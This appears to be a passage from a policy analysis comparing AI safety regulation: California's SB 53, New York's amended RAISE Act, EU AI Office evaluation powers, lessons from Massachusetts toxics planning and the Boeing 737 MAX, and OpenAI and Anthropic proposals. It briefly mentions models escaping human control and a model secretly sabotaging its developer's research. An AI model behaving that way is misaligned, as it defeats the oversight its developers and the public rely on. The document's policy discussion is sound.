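Frontier AI doesn't fit either condition uniformly, which suggests treating its risks differently:

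- Companies already know many good methods for protecting model weights from theft, such as encryption and limits on staff access. A government could require some of these directly.
- Testers can measure how long it takes experts to get around a model's safeguards against misuse, so a minimum outcome is possible, at least for attacks the testers think of.
- Nobody has an agreed method for preventing a model from escaping human control, or a reliable way to measure the danger. A planning rule is probably the best available option for now.

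SB 53 uses planning rules for all three.

Massachusetts provides some of the best evidence on whether such rules work. A 1989 law requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to study where they use them, estimate what the alternatives would cost, and write a plan for using less. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, but the factory doesn't have to carry it out.

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 plants across the country to study planning laws of this kind in Massachusetts and 13 other states. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases by about 30% more than other plants did, but the benefit disappeared after about six years. Perhaps plants found the cheap reductions when they wrote their first plans and had fewer left to find later.

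The size of this benefit is somewhat uncertain because plants must report their releases only if they use more than a set amount of a chemical. Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below the threshold and stopped reporting. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in corporate climate targets: companies stopped mentioning many of them.

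These results are encouraging for laws that make companies think about risks, but they provide little evidence about fining companies for breaking their own plans. A Massachusetts factory had little reason to leave an ambitious option out of its plan, because listing the option created no legal duty to adopt it. An AI developer in California, by contrast, can be fined for breaking any promise in its framework.

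A law could require developers to consider a long list of safeguards and explain why they rejected any of them, without making the analysis itself binding. It could impose fines only for violating a much shorter list of minimum requirements. Developers would still have reasons to write a flattering analysis, but considering an expensive safeguard wouldn't increase their legal exposure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

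Even an outside standard can fail if the company checks its own compliance. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the safety rules but authorized Boeing employees to approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its September 2020 final report that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight.

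The committee found, for example, that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential "undue pressure".

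Boeing also had financial reasons to minimize the changes to the plane. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Drawing attention to a powerful new flight-control system would have made that requirement more likely.

The FAA maintained that the plane had complied with its certification rules. The committee argued that two crashes by a compliant plane showed that the regulatory system needed repair. The standard was inadequate, and the people best placed to notice this worked for the company that would have had to pay to meet a stricter one.

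Delegation doesn't always end this way. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which flying became extremely safe. But the Boeing case suggests that an inspector's independence can matter more than access. Boeing's representatives could see almost everything, but their careers depended on Boeing. Proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies should therefore specify who pays them, who can remove them, and whether they can report directly to a regulator.

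### New York's ban on dangerous releases

New York briefly had a law that required a minimum outcome from AI developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

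New York dropped the RAISE Act's general ban on releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed in March, replaced the RAISE Act's rules with a close copy of California's. From January 2027, developers will have to publish a framework and follow it. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

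Cooley also reports that the amendment removed an audit requirement, but the version Hochul signed in December didn't have one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces the requirement to the bill as lawmakers first introduced it.

Under the original Act, the state could have penalized Developer B for an unreasonably dangerous release even if B had kept every promise it made. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson of DLA Piper called such duties "fundamentally different" from describing risks. Under the amended Act, B's own wording again determines most of what it must do.

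The old ban's term, "unreasonable", was no more precise than "appropriate", so a developer with an ambiguous test result couldn't have known in advance whether a court would agree with its decision. But a court would have decided what the term meant, and the company couldn't have deleted it.

The amended Act has a requirement that resembles a licence. No large developer may develop or deploy a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule. But New York's statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not whether the models are safe. Failing to file one costs $1,000 a day.

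New York gave its regulator potentially more useful powers to make rules implementing the Act and to consider additional reporting requirements. The regulator could probably use them to require a standard format or a complete list of changes without new legislation. A rule setting a minimum level of safety would be harder to defend in court, because the Act mentions reporting and publication but not limits on risk.

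### The European power to evaluate models

The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model directly when the company's information isn't enough to assess compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the European Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

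The Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €500 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, roughly 15 times the maximum California could impose for one violation.

These powers weaken the incentive to promise little, because a vague framework does not protect a developer from a bad evaluation result. It might also prompt an evaluation by leaving the AI Office with too little information. But neither the Act nor the Code of Practice sets a numerical limit on systemic risk, so officials would still have to decide how much risk is too much. The Office also needs staff who can test models about as well as the developers can, or at least judge the experts it hires.

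### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that the attack hadn't triggered any of the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

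Such a duty would apply whatever a company had written in its framework. But the definition is narrow enough to exclude a model that secretly sabotages its developer's research. A duty to monitor can also be weak if the law sets no standard for the monitoring. Such a duty might allow the after-the-fact monitoring that OpenAI itself had considered inadequate in February.

OpenAI went further in a later statement, calling for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company also supported bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

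Anthropic's chief executive made broader proposals in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can be used to build better AI, and government control over the pace of development. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The last two elements are close to a licence, since a company could keep every promise in its framework and still have to wait.

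Amodei also defends voluntary promises. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is an executive's account of his own strategy, but it supports the idea that researchers reward strong promises. Amodei still wants legislation, because competition also pushes companies toward weaker promises.

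Anthropic's main stated reason for dropping its promise to pause was that competitors would carry on. A binding rule on developers would remove that reason only if it covered the competitors that matter, and a US law can't stop a foreign developer from building models abroad.

The proposals also face political obstacles. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, suggests that their prospects could improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the White House may resist. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more moderate ones have become law.

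### How much detail to require

California could improve its existing system by requiring more detailed frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect this early choice to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Requiring more detail may be difficult because, as Cooley notes, SB 53 doesn't give the agency that administers it the broad rulemaking power that New York's regulator has.

Detail wouldn't guarantee strong promises, either. If California required detail everywhere and did nothing else, developers could describe a few easy tests at great length.

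The most useful details are those an outsider needs to check a promise. A developer could state which tests it will run, when it will run them, what results would delay a release, and who can overrule those results. Its description of its general philosophy could be brief. Publishing these details would show when a developer has promised little, but someone would still have to object.

### When an external baseline is most needed

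Four conditions strengthen the case for a minimum standard from outside:

- The harm falls mostly on outsiders, as it did with the pollution that Responsible Care failed to reduce.
- The harm is rare or irreversible. A company can neglect a small chance of disaster for years without any visible effect, and nobody can correct the standard in time if the first failure is catastrophic.
- Readers can't judge quality. A company that gets no credit for a strong promise has little reason to make one.
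- Competitors can undercut a careful company. A promise that delays a product costs more when a rival can release its own product immediately.

The table applies these conditions to several subjects on which AI developers make promises. The entries are rough judgements.

| Subject of the promise | Harm to outsiders | Rare or irreversible | Hard for readers to judge | Easy to undercut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
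| Preventing help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Securing model weights | Yes | Yes, since nobody can recall a stolen copy | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring experimental agents | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving accurate medical answers | Mostly harms users | Sometimes | Partly | Somewhat |
| Keeping refusals short and polite | No | No | No | No |

The case is strong for the first three subjects. It is weak for the last because users can see when a chatbot lectures them and switch to another, so its developer can reasonably write the rule. Medical advice falls in between. Outsiders can test it with thousands of prompts, but a patient may not recognize a bad answer, and existing laws on negligence or consumer protection may already set a minimum standard.

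Under these conditions, self-written standards are likely to be too weak. But a government might not write better ones, and opponents of external standards have good reasons to doubt that it would.

### Objections to a baseline

Governments may set a standard before they know enough, an argument Newsom made when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he rejected rules that weren't "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

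This is a good argument against detailed technical rules that are hard to change, but a much weaker one against lists of changes or independent audits, which don't require anyone to know the right level of safety. Lawmakers can also plan for revision. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and that rulemaking keep the guidance up to date, with procedural and judicial checks on the agency's discretion. Waiting is also riskier when the harm is irreversible. A bad rule about biological weapons might waste millions of dollars, but many people could die without a good one.

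A required minimum can also become the most that companies do. If the state requires ten tests, a developer that runs thirty may conclude that the other twenty are unnecessary. Customers may assume that every legal model is safe enough and stop rewarding companies that do more. The danger is greatest when the minimum is far below what careful companies already do.

Enforcing both the minimum and any stricter promise in a company's framework can reduce this effect, although the company could still withdraw the stricter promise. Liability for harm also helps. The duties in Illinois's Act are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so meeting them doesn't relieve a company of its other legal duties. Someone injured by a model could still argue that a careful developer would have run all thirty tests. The minimum may also prevent more harm at a company that was below it than it causes when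 another company lowers its standards to meet it. Whether it reduces harm overall depends on how many companies are on each side and how dangerous their models are.

Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" by imposing costs that newer companies can't easily afford. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted similar accusations against Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

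Revenue thresholds partly address this objection, because a small start-up would have to follow the new rules only if lawmakers extended SB 53's main duties to it. Kimura also accepts that a rule can benefit OpenAI and still be necessary. A self-interested proposal deserves suspicion, though less than a framework the company writes alone.

Large companies could do more harm by persuading officials to adopt a minimum standard that the companies already meet. Their existing practices would then gain official approval without becoming any safer. Before adopting a minimum standard, a regulator could compare it with what each large company does now and publish how many would have to change. If none would, the standard might still prevent backsliding, but it would not make any current model safer.
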